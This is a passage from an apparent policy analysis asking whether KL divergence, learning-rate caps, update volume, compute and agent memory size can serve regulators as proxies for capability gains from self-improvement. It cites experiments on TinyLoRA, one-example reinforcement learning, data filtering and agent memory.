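A KL limit is partly an outcome test, because nobody can calculate the divergence from the planned settings alone. Someone has to run the updated model, even if only after a trial step, and the result depends on which prompts they choose. The comparison is easier to run than a capability test because it needs no correct answers or grader. But like Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger, it measures difference rather than ability, so the travel company's new house style could produce a large divergence with no gain in capability.

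A small divergence can also accompany a large gain on a narrow task. Suppose the original model succeeds at a task with probability s. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest model that always succeeds is the one that keeps the original's successful answers in their existing proportions and drops the failures. Its divergence from the original, with the new model first, works out at

KL = ln(1 / s)

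For the refund that the agent gets right once in 200 tries, this is 5.3 for a whole answer, or about 0.01 per token if the answer is 500 tokens long. If only one prompt in a thousand asks for such a refund, the average over all prompts is about 0.005 per answer, even though the agent has gone from almost always wrong to always right on these refunds.

The logarithm also makes KL divergence a poor guide to whether training has elicited an ability or created one. Training a model to do a task at which the original succeeds once in a trillion tries requires a divergence of only 27.6, about five times as much as the refund. Different training methods can also produce the same gain with quite different divergences. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning matched supervised fine-tuning on the new task while changing the model's outputs much less, so a KL limit strict enough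 to block supervised fine-tuning could permit an equal gain by reinforcement learning.

### What a lower rate does achieve

The best-established benefit is stability. Near its minimum, the loss for a single weight looks roughly like ½hw², where h measures how sharply it curves. The gradient is hw, so a step of plain gradient descent gives

w_new = (1 − ηh) · w

If η is greater than 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and training diverges. With h = 1,000, the rate has to stay below 0.002. Operators already have good reason to respect this limit, since a model that fails to train is useless to them.

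Lower learning rates also tend to reduce forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several rates and compared them at points where they fitted the training data equally well. Models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. This happens because the change in a model's internal representations grows in proportion to step length, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Reaching the same loss in longer steps therefore disturbs more of what the model already knew.

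A cap on the learning rate could help a regulator who wants updates to leave safety training intact. The nine older abilities that Joshi and colleagues tracked include refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In their tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by about one point and preserved nine points on the older abilities.

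This result is awkward for a rule against capability growth, though, because a rate cap may steer operators towards updates that add new abilities while largely preserving old ones. On chemistry, the settings chosen to balance learning and retention gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on the older abilities. The settings chosen for the new task alone gained 2.2 points more but lost another 7.1, so the gentler, balanced update left the model more capable overall.

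A low rate restricts learning in some cases. On the bar-exam questions, ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older abilities. When Joshi and colleagues allowed older abilities to drop by no more than two points, the best gain was only 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) likewise reports that simply lowering the rate reduces forgetting but leaves the model behind on the new task. It proposes taking smaller steps on batches where the loss is high and larger ones as the model improves. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) instead mixes data from the original training into the fine-tuning, which allows a high rate without significant forgetting. As such methods spread, a low rate will be less necessary for keeping older abilities, and a cap will restrict new ones less.

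The last benefit of a cap is that it gives monitors more time to notice a change. The Sunday update takes about ten minutes on one H100 chip. If the company cut its rate to a tenth and took ten times as many steps with the same batch size, the update would take 100 minutes, but smaller batches or more chips could remove most of the added time. A cap helps more when a rule also sets how often the operator must check the model. With a check every 100 steps and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, Adam would rarely move any weight by more than 0.002 between checks. The first checks should come early, because Rofin and colleagues found that internal representations shift fastest at the start of fine-tuning.

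## How closely the volume of updates tracks capability gains

A cap on the learning rate restricts little unless regulators also measure how much training takes place. They could count the parameters changed, the tokens used, the gradient steps taken or the compute spent. All four counts are hard to relate to capability gains, because teaching a model facts it lacks takes a lot of training, while making it reliable at something it can already partly do may take very little, and a training log doesn't show which of these happened.

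### Thirteen parameters

The most extreme evidence on parameters comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, in which Morris and colleagues tested how small an update could be and still improve a model's mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 7.6 billion parameters, using Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

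Even at its smallest setting, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues got below that with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W_new = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of the frozen weights W and capture their strongest directions. The matrices P₁ to Pₖ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, which many layers can share. Thirteen such numbers, at 16 bits each, take 26 bytes.

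After training on 8,523 hard maths problems, the model's average score on six maths tests rose as follows:

| Parameters trained | Average score | Share of the gain from full training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66 per cent |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87 per cent |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96 per cent |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100 per cent |

The travel company's LoRA add-on has 44 million parameters. A regulator could cut that to 100,000 and still allow nearly all of the improvement in this table.

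The figures are rough. Two of the six tests have only 30 and 40 questions, yet they account for almost two-thirds of the gain from training 13 parameters. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from other researchers' earlier work. The starting point is also uncertain on GSM8K, a set of short word problems. Training 13 parameters raised the score from 76 to 91 per cent in one of the paper's experiments, a gain of 15 points, but from 88.2 to 91.8 per cent in its main table, a gain of 3.6 points.

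Larger models needed smaller updates. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, training 16 parameters produced only 29 per cent of the gain from full training, while training 13 parameters in the larger model produced 66 per cent. If this trend continues, as Morris and colleagues expect, a fixed cap on the number of trained parameters will become less restrictive as models grow.

The training method mattered even more. In the GSM8K experiment where accuracy started at 76 per cent, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Reinforcement learning reached 91 and 95 per cent with the same parameter counts. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

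Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what the model has to absorb under each method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including its wording and layout. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. This explanation is a hypothesis, but other researchers have since measured how much models store under each method.

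### How much an update can store

Researchers measure storage by training a model on random tokens, as Tan, Du and Feng (2026) did in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* Each of their sequences has 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), and a sequence carries 704 bits. Random text has no grammar or facts from which to predict the next token, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it must have memorised the other 404 bits.

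Tan and colleagues found that LoRA add-ons to a small model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained the whole model. Studies of initial training give similar figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when a model had seen each fact 1,000 times, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.6 bits in *How much do language models memorize?* *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes this work as a range of 2 to 4 bits. However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in its models. Storage still rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a parameter count can track storage well. But a regulator would have to measure the bits stored per parameter for each kind of model.

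The rate also depends on where the parameters are and how long training lasts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues stored 2.27 bits per parameter in add-ons to the layers that process each token separately, but only 0.53 in add-ons to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. In the small model, stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 reduced storage by 14 to 34 per cent, so training for sixteen times as many steps increased it by at most about half.

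These rates make a parameter cap useful against memorisation. At 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, the travel company's 44-million-parameter add-on could hold 88 to 150 million bits. If the model needs 3 bits to memorise a typical ticket token, because it can already partly predict the text, the company's 5,000 weekly tickets take up 15 million bits. The add-on could hold all of them several times over. An add-on with 100,000 parameters could hold only about 70 to 110 tickets.

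The same cap would do almost nothing to stop the gain in mathematics. The 13-parameter update contains at most 208 bits, enough for about six ten-digit telephone numbers, so it can't have taught the model much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights already held the knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer.

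Tan and colleagues also compared the two training methods directly by training the same add-on to do three-digit addition, with secret numbers planted in some of the training records. At equal accuracy on addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of those in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and the model almost never guessed a secret.

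Two updates that train the same number of parameters can carry different risks, which matters for a rule on self-improvement. A supervised update might put a new list of security holes into the agent's weights, and a small enough cap on trained parameters would prevent that. A reinforcement-learning update of the same size is less likely to add such a list, but may make the agent much better at using what it already knows about security.

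### What a limit on information does and doesn't restrict

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) make productive use of small updates in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They want to guarantee that a model's success on its training problems will carry over to new problems of the same kind. A model that can store a lot may simply have memorised the answers, while a very small update has no room to do that. Their guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ, takes this form when each answer is either right or wrong:

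true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

C is the size of the update in bits (7,726 in their maths experiment), m is the number of training problems (456,285), and n is the number of attempts at each (64). With δ at 0.05, the deduction is about 8.6 percentage points. They deduct another two points because they tested on a sample of the problems.

The deduction grows with the size of the update. If the travel company trained its 44-million-parameter add-on on the same problems and stored each parameter in 2.3 bits, the deduction would be nearly 1,000 percentage points. The guarantee would then be that accuracy is at least minus 900 per cent, which is useless because accuracy cannot be below zero.

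A limit on C restricts how much of an apparent gain can be memorisation, but not how large the real gain can be. A small update can produce a large gain because most of the capability it draws on is already in the frozen model, which has 4 billion parameters in this experiment. With updates of 3,426 to 7,987 bits, Zhu and colleagues guaranteed accuracies 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's measured scores in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. A regulator would be wrong to take the small size of these updates as a sign of a small gain, since it shows that the gain is real by limiting how much the updates could have memorised.

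A limit on an update's size doesn't restrict the work that goes into finding it. Zhu and colleagues first train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary LoRA add-on of rank 64. They then teach a "student" to imitate it, training only 3,984 parameters and rounding each to one of five possible values. The student keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance, although its update is nearly 15,000 times as compressible on average. An inspector who measured only the student's finished file would miss most of the training.

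The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems, so Zhu and colleagues had to test the students on labelled questions from other fields. The student trained on mathematics also improved on general knowledge, with a guaranteed score 25.9 points above the untrained model's. A bound on C wouldn't have shown this improvement, because it covers only the training subject.

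### One training problem

The number of training examples can also be a misleading measure of capability gains. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

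Training on a single example can still involve a lot of training. At each step the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem, and the best results came after about 2,000 steps, or roughly two million attempts. The software adjusted the weights eight times per step, for a total of about 16,000 gradient steps. If an attempt averages 1,000 tokens, the model trained on about 2 billion tokens of its own writing. A cap on examples would allow this run, but a cap on tokens would probably catch it if the rule counts text the model generates itself.

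The model was solving its training problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising. Between steps 500 and 2,000, its average on six maths tests rose by another 9.9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the later improvement partly to a term in the training objective that encourages varied answers. In a run that used a different training problem and left out that term, scores improved little after step 150.

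The model can't have learned much mathematics from the problem itself. One problem that worked nearly as well was to find the speed of wind on a sail, and its last step is taking the cube root of 2,048. The official answer is 12.8, which is rounded incorrectly, and the untrained model already gave the correctly rounded answer, 12.7, in 58 per cent of its attempts.

### Answer format and leaked test questions

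Much of the gain came from how the model formatted its answers. The test software extracts the final answer from a box, and the untrained model boxed one in only about 60 per cent of its responses. Wang and colleagues trained another copy on the sail problem and rewarded any answer the software could read, right or wrong. That copy scored 65.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 72.8 per cent for a copy trained on the same problem with a reward for the right answer, so about four-fifths of the improvement could come from format alone.

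Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Twenty steps of training that only encouraged variety, with no reward, raised the score to 63.4 per cent. Training with 929,725 as the supposedly correct answer to the sail problem raised it to 64.4 per cent.

Training on correct answers did more than teach format. Across the six tests, format training raised the average score from 17.6 to 29.2 per cent, while training on correct answers raised it to 35.0. On some tests, scores kept improving after the share of boxed answers had levelled off. Wang and colleagues also had a second language model look for correct answers outside the box, and its marks hardly differed from the marking software's. They conclude that format explains a large part of the gain but not all of it, and that this also holds for training on the full set of problems.

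If the test questions were in Qwen's original training data, a small update might also raise its scores by helping it recall memorised solutions. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have found signs of this leakage in Qwen. In their own tests, Llama, a model family from Meta, needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance, which is consistent with leakage in Qwen but doesn't prove it. They also point out that the two families differ in design, and that their findings cover only mathematics.

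Results on Llama are less dramatic, but they also show no close link between volume and gain. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2. The number of problems mattered more for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no special maths training. Its score rose from 3.2 per cent to 43.6 with one problem, 53.0 with 16 and 57.2 with 1,209.

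### Whether an elicited ability counts as growth

If these updates mostly elicited abilities that Qwen already had, a rule that ignored elicitation would permit all of them, even though an ability that has just become reliable can be as dangerous as a new one. But a rule that counted every higher score as growth would treat a correction to the answer format as self-improvement.

The choice of baseline offers a way out. Wang and colleagues also tried putting the sail problem into the prompt as an example, without any training. Taking that result as the starting point makes the gain from training look very different:

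| Model | Starting point | MATH500 before training | After training on the sail problem | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | ordinary prompt | 36.0 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | example in the prompt | 59.0 | 72.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | trained on format only | 65.4 | 72.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | ordinary prompt | 51.0 | 79.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | example in the prompt | 75.4 | 79.2 | 3.8 |

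A capability gain is a change in what a system can do when used well, so the comparison should start from the best result testers can get from the old version. For the larger model, that would cut the measured gain from 28.2 points to 3.8. A regulator could count only improvements over the old version's best recorded result as growth.

Under this rule, an ability that testers missed before release would count as growth when it appeared later. This is slightly unfair to an operator whose model had the ability from the start. But it places responsibility for poor testing on the party that can test the model beforehand, and it gives the operator a reason to search thoroughly for hidden abilities early. The rule still doesn't justify a cap on update volume, because the regulator would be measuring growth with two capability tests.

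### Gradient steps when the knowledge is missing

The evidence for counting training steps is better when the original training left something out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

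O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about those topics. They used 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps, at the travel company's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The filtered models remained weak on the dangerous topics after far more training than it had taken to undo earlier safeguards. Those safeguards, which researchers add after the original training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

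How much a model gains from fine-tuning can depend on the starting model. O'Brien and colleagues took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics but leaves the underlying knowledge largely in place. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. With the same data, learning rate and number of steps, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology knowledge, while the filtered models gained none.

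No cap on training steps could treat both updates correctly. A cap that allowed the Wikipedia training would wrongly pass the circuit-broken model, and one that blocked it would raise a false alarm for the filtered models. The updates differed because of what each model already contained, so a regulator would have to know how the developer had made the model safe.

These experiments tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not the ability to do laboratory work. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Some guesswork probably remained. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, scores often rose, which suggests that the models were learning to take the test.

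The models were also small, and their further training did not go much beyond 300 million tokens. That is about 1/1,800 of their original training, a far larger share than the travel company's weekly update. Ten thousand steps are not necessarily safe for every model that lacks some piece of knowledge, because a short list of facts, such as passwords, takes far less training to learn than a scientific field.

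A model can also get missing knowledge from its prompt, without any change to its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it well.

### Compute

Compute depends on both the number of tokens and the size of the model, so it avoids some of these problems. It includes the two million attempts at a single problem, and it is nearly the same whether an engineer trains 13 parameters or all of them, because the error signal still has to pass through the whole model. But it doesn't distinguish elicitation from teaching any better than the number of steps does.

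The paper on 13 parameters gives enough detail for an estimate. The run behind the six-test average made three passes over 8,523 problems, with eight attempts at each. Assume that an attempt and its prompt average 1,000 tokens. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, on top of the usual six for training on it:

attempts = 8,523 × 3 × 8 ≈ 205,000

tokens = 205,000 × 1,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10⁸

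compute = (2 + 6) × 7.6 × 10⁹ × 2.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP for this model. The European Commission's threshold for a significant modification is a third of that, 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 22,000 times the compute of the 13-parameter run. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the run would have used less than one five-thousandth of the threshold.

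This run would exceed the much lower cap of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a week worked out earlier for the travel company. The shorter GSM8K run would probably stay under it, since its 90,000 attempts, at 500 tokens each, come to about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The next table compares the volumes, again assuming 1,000 tokens per attempt for the two reinforcement-learning runs:

| | Travel company's Sunday update | 13-parameter run | One-example run | Biology fine-tuning of filtered models |
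|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 44 million | 13 | 1.5 billion | all 6.9 billion, or a LoRA add-on |
| Gradient steps | 235 | about 100 | about 16,000 | about 9,300 |
| Tokens | 15 million | 205 million | 2 billion | 305 million |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Effect | unknown | 9.8 points on six maths tests | 18.1 points on six maths tests, much of it format | still weak on the topics taught |

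The 13-parameter run and the biology fine-tuning used almost the same compute. The 13-parameter run substantially improved a model's mathematics scores, while the biology fine-tuning left models weak at the subject it was meant to teach. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a threshold on compute would treat the two runs alike. A threshold on steps would rank the 13-parameter run below an ordinary Sunday update.

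Compute predicts results better when everything else stays the same. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the progress of reinforcement-learning runs:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B equal to 1, the model has made 80 per cent of that gain at four times C_mid and 90 per cent at nine times. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted its later performance well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip).

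An operator who repeats one training recipe could therefore forecast the gain from more compute. But the ceiling A differs between recipes, and a regulator can't infer it from the amount of compute. Additional compute also yields smaller gains further along the curve. When Wang and colleagues trained their small maths model on 1,209 problems for 2,000 steps, its test scores didn't improve significantly in the second half, though both halves would count equally towards a cap on compute.

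In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured improvements made after training by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase the original training compute to get the same benefit. A gain of five means that a technique helps as much as five times the original training compute would have. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included prompting and tools as well as fine-tuning, had gains above five on the benchmarks they considered, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

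Those figures describe models from 2023 and depend on the benchmark, so regulators shouldn't rely on them now, but the method is still useful. If a company's updates used 1 per cent of the original training compute and had a compute-equivalent gain of five, a threshold of one third of the original compute would miss an improvement equivalent to training with five times as much compute.

### When volume is informative

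Update volume tracks capability gains reasonably well when supervised training covers material that a model lacks. The number of trained parameters limits how much the model can memorise, and results from the filtered models show that a broad subject can take more than 300 million tokens to teach. A regulator could set a cap or trigger on tokens of new material and calibrate it by experiment, for which Pacchiardi and colleagues' protocol for calibrating proxies would be suitable. Repeated data would need separate treatment, since a second pass over the same data adds no new facts but may reinforce the old ones.

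For reinforcement learning, update volume is a poor guide to capability gains until someone has measured how often the untrained model succeeds, over many attempts, at tasks that require the abilities that worry the regulator. Li and Liu's odds formula implies that training can make an occasional success reliable but may do almost nothing for an extremely rare one. An operator could therefore sample the agent's attempts before Sunday's training and send the agent for a full test if it succeeded even occasionally.

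Sampling takes far less work than testing after every update whether an ability has grown, and the operator can reuse the results until the model changes substantially. It misses abilities too rare for the sample to detect, so very large reinforcement-learning runs still need a trigger based on update volume. The 13-parameter run suggests that a trigger near a third of the original compute would be far too high, but no published experiment has yet established a better threshold for language models in general.

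## How closely memory size and context length track capability gains

An agent can also improve without training by saving notes and scripts, and no measure of update volume captures these gains. A regulator could try to limit them by capping the size of the agent's memory store or its context length.

### How an agent with frozen weights improves

A model with frozen weights applies the same calculation to whatever text it receives, so its answers improve only if the text does. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a simple loop that does this:

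1. The software puts a new problem, x, and the current memory, M, into the model's context.
2. The model writes an answer, y.
3. A second call to the model, with different instructions, judges whether the answer looks right and whether any of it would help with other problems.
4. That call adds, corrects or deletes entries, and the new memory goes in with the next problem.

In symbols,

y = Gen(x, M)

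M_new = Cur(M, x, y)

where Gen and Cur are the same frozen model with two sets of instructions. Nobody gives the second call the right answer, so it can save mistakes as well.

The travel company's agent could save a fact (this customer wants her invoices in German), a worked solution (how it rebooked a cancelled group tour), code (the refund script) or a lesson from a failure (check whether the hotel has charged the card before promising a refund). The fact helps with one customer, while the lesson may help with hundreds of tickets and the script can calculate refunds for bookings the agent has never seen.

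When the memory store no longer fits in the context, the software has to choose which entries the model reads. It usually converts each entry and each new problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the entries closest to the problem. Reading more passages generally helped in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), but ten passages of 4,096 tokens took up about 40,000 tokens of context.

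### Larger stores of facts

The best evidence that memory size matters comes from systems that look up facts. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy kept rising as the store grew. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that searched fewer than 100 billion tokens beat the 13-billion-parameter version that had no store. Results on medical exam questions, which need more reasoning, were mixed.

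Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, isolated the effect of size. They split 264 million web documents into 12 roughly equal parts and let models search between one and all of them. The search method stayed the same, and the model always read the best eight passages. The scores below measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones, out of 100:

| Parts of the store searched | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
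|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 42.4 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| 12 | 47.9 | 48.7 |

The smaller model with two parts outscored the larger model with one, so doubling the store helped more than doubling the model. But later doublings helped the smaller model less. Going from one part to two added 3.9 points, while going from four to eight added only 0.6.

Ning and colleagues explain the gains with two quantities:

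share of questions newly answered = coverage × utilisation

A larger store raised the chance that a retrieved passage contained the answer (coverage), but hardly changed how efficiently the models turned such passages into correct answers (utilisation).

Memory size is therefore a fair guide to factual coverage when the added text resembles the existing text, as it did in this experiment. But the experiment used far more text than most deployed agents do. One part held 22 million documents, about 2,000 times as many as Airbnb's support system searches.

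### Better content in a smaller store

The size of a memory store predicts capability much less well when the stores being compared differ in content. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retrieval stores built from different sources. Without a store, the model scored 46.9 on competition maths problems. It scored 52.7 with a store of mathematical web pages and proofs, and 45.9 with a filtered web crawl more than ten times as large.

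The combined store, of 380 billion words, did better on average than any single source. It also beat the 1.4-trillion-token store on three of four subject groups in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although it was about a third of the size. Filtering may not explain all of the smaller store's advantage, since it included educational texts that the larger one lacked.

"Size in bytes" needs a definition, because an index of the same text can vary widely in size. The lists of numbers used to search the combined store would take up 5.4 terabytes uncompressed. Lyu and colleagues compressed them to 456 gigabytes. Compressing them further, to 125 gigabytes, lowered the average score by about one point.

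### The program that solved the Game of 24

The clearest case of a small entry with a large effect comes from Suzgun and colleagues. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, the player can make 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). They gave two models 100 of these puzzles in sequence, with these success rates:

| Set-up | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
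|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no memory | 10% | 12% |
| Full instructions, empty memory | 19% | 10% |
| Similar past answers copied into the prompt | 6% | 11% |
| Curated memory | 93% | 14% |
| Curated memory, with retrieval of past answers | 99% | 14% |

Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried the possible combinations, saved it, and used it from then on. The often-quoted rise from 10 to 99 per cent slightly overstates the effect of memory, because the full instructions, which encourage the model to write code, alone raised the score to 19 per cent. Memory added the remaining 80 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic without code, and gained almost nothing.

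Some of the other headline gains are smaller when measured against the fairer baseline. GPT-4o's score on a 2024 maths competition doubled from 20 to 40 per cent with memory, but the model scored 36.7 per cent with the full instructions and an empty memory, one question out of 30 below its score with memory.

Both models are now old, and a current one might write the program without help from memory. GPT-4o could also do this, so a tester who had asked for a program would probably have found the ability at the start. Memory led GPT-4o to use the program on every puzzle.

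### A megabyte of logs and a kilobyte of code

Suppose the puzzles use whole numbers from 1 to 13, which gives 1,820 different sets of four. For each set, a program can try every order of the numbers (24), every choice of three operations (4³ = 64) and every arrangement of brackets (5):

24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions

A computer can check these in a fraction of a second with a program that fits in a kilobyte. Suppose another agent saves a megabyte of transcripts of puzzles it has solved, at 2 kilobytes each.

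| | Chat logs | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000,000 bytes | 1,000 bytes |
| Sets covered, numbers up to 13 | at most 500 of 1,820 | all 1,820 |
| Sets covered, numbers up to 100 | at most 500 of 4.4 million | all 4.4 million |
| Sets covered per kilobyte, numbers up to 13 | 0.5 | 1,820 |

A model might learn a general method from the logs, so 500 isn't a strict ceiling. But copying similar past answers into GPT-4o's prompt left it at 6 per cent.

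A 10-kilobyte cap would wrongly block the logs and wrongly allow the program. To exclude the program, a regulator would have to set the cap below a kilobyte, or about 250 tokens, which is room for a few customers' preferences. Even that might fail, because a model that can write the program may need only a one-line reminder to write one that tries every combination, and that reminder takes up less than 100 bytes.

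### Experiments that vary an agent's memory

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, come closest to testing a memory cap on a working agent. Their agents at IBM practised in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email and payments. After each practice task, the model wrote one to three short lessons, and the software merged near-duplicates into guidelines. The researchers then tested each model on 168 new tasks with different numbers of its own guidelines, keeping the weights and scaffold fixed:

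| Model | Guidelines supplied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | all 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | none | 39.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 53.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 29, chosen for each task | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | all 199 | 51.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the stronger model, kept improving as its memory grew, while gpt-oss-120b did best with a small selection from its memory. A third model, GLM-5, scored 87.5 per cent with or without its 72 guidelines. Most of these figures come from single runs, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of less than about five tasks, or three points, as noise. DeepSeek gained 16 tasks in total, while gpt-oss-120b's best result was only seven tasks above its result with the full set.

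Even here, content varied along with size. The model wrote the 12 guidelines as a summary when asked for a short list of rules, whereas the 191 included 144 lessons that had come up only once. Those 144 lessons seem to have produced most of the gain.

DeepSeek's full set was also tiny. The software sent the guidelines again at every step of a task, so the extra text per step gives their approximate length:

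(263,000 / 19.3) − (148,000 / 18.4) ≈ 5,600 tokens

The numbers in brackets are tokens per task divided by steps per task, with and without the guidelines. At four characters per token, this is about 22 kilobytes. The travel company's store is more than 2,000 times as large, and most of it is customers' preferences.

The agent's starting ability predicted better than size where memory would help. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several variants. On scenarios of medium difficulty, the share in which DeepSeek completed every variant rose from 62.5 to 93.8 per cent. On the hardest scenarios, gpt-oss-120b's share rose only from 4.8 to 9.5 per cent. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that memory mostly turns near misses into successes, much as reinforcement learning makes an occasional success reliable.

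They also tested a rival method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a "playbook" of separate entries and edits them individually. With DeepSeek, the playbook added 413,000 tokens of processing per task and IBM's guidelines added 115,000, but the gains were similar, at 8.4 and 9.5 points respectively.

In other experiments, the method of choosing entries mattered more than memory size. In *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), raising an agent's memory limit from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens had little effect, partly because the model read only part of its memory at a time. In *FlexA-Mem* (2026), an agent with a 4,000-token memory did about as well on AppWorld as one given its full history. On a fact-recall test, one memory method did much worse than another at 4,000 tokens but better at 32,000.

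### Skill libraries

A skill library is a store of procedures, often with code, that an agent can use. Adding skills can make an agent worse because it has more to choose from when finding the right one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) varied a library from 5 to 200 skills while keeping the mix of similar and dissimilar skills constant. Accuracy at choosing the right skill rose slightly up to about 20 skills, then fell to half its maximum at around 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini.

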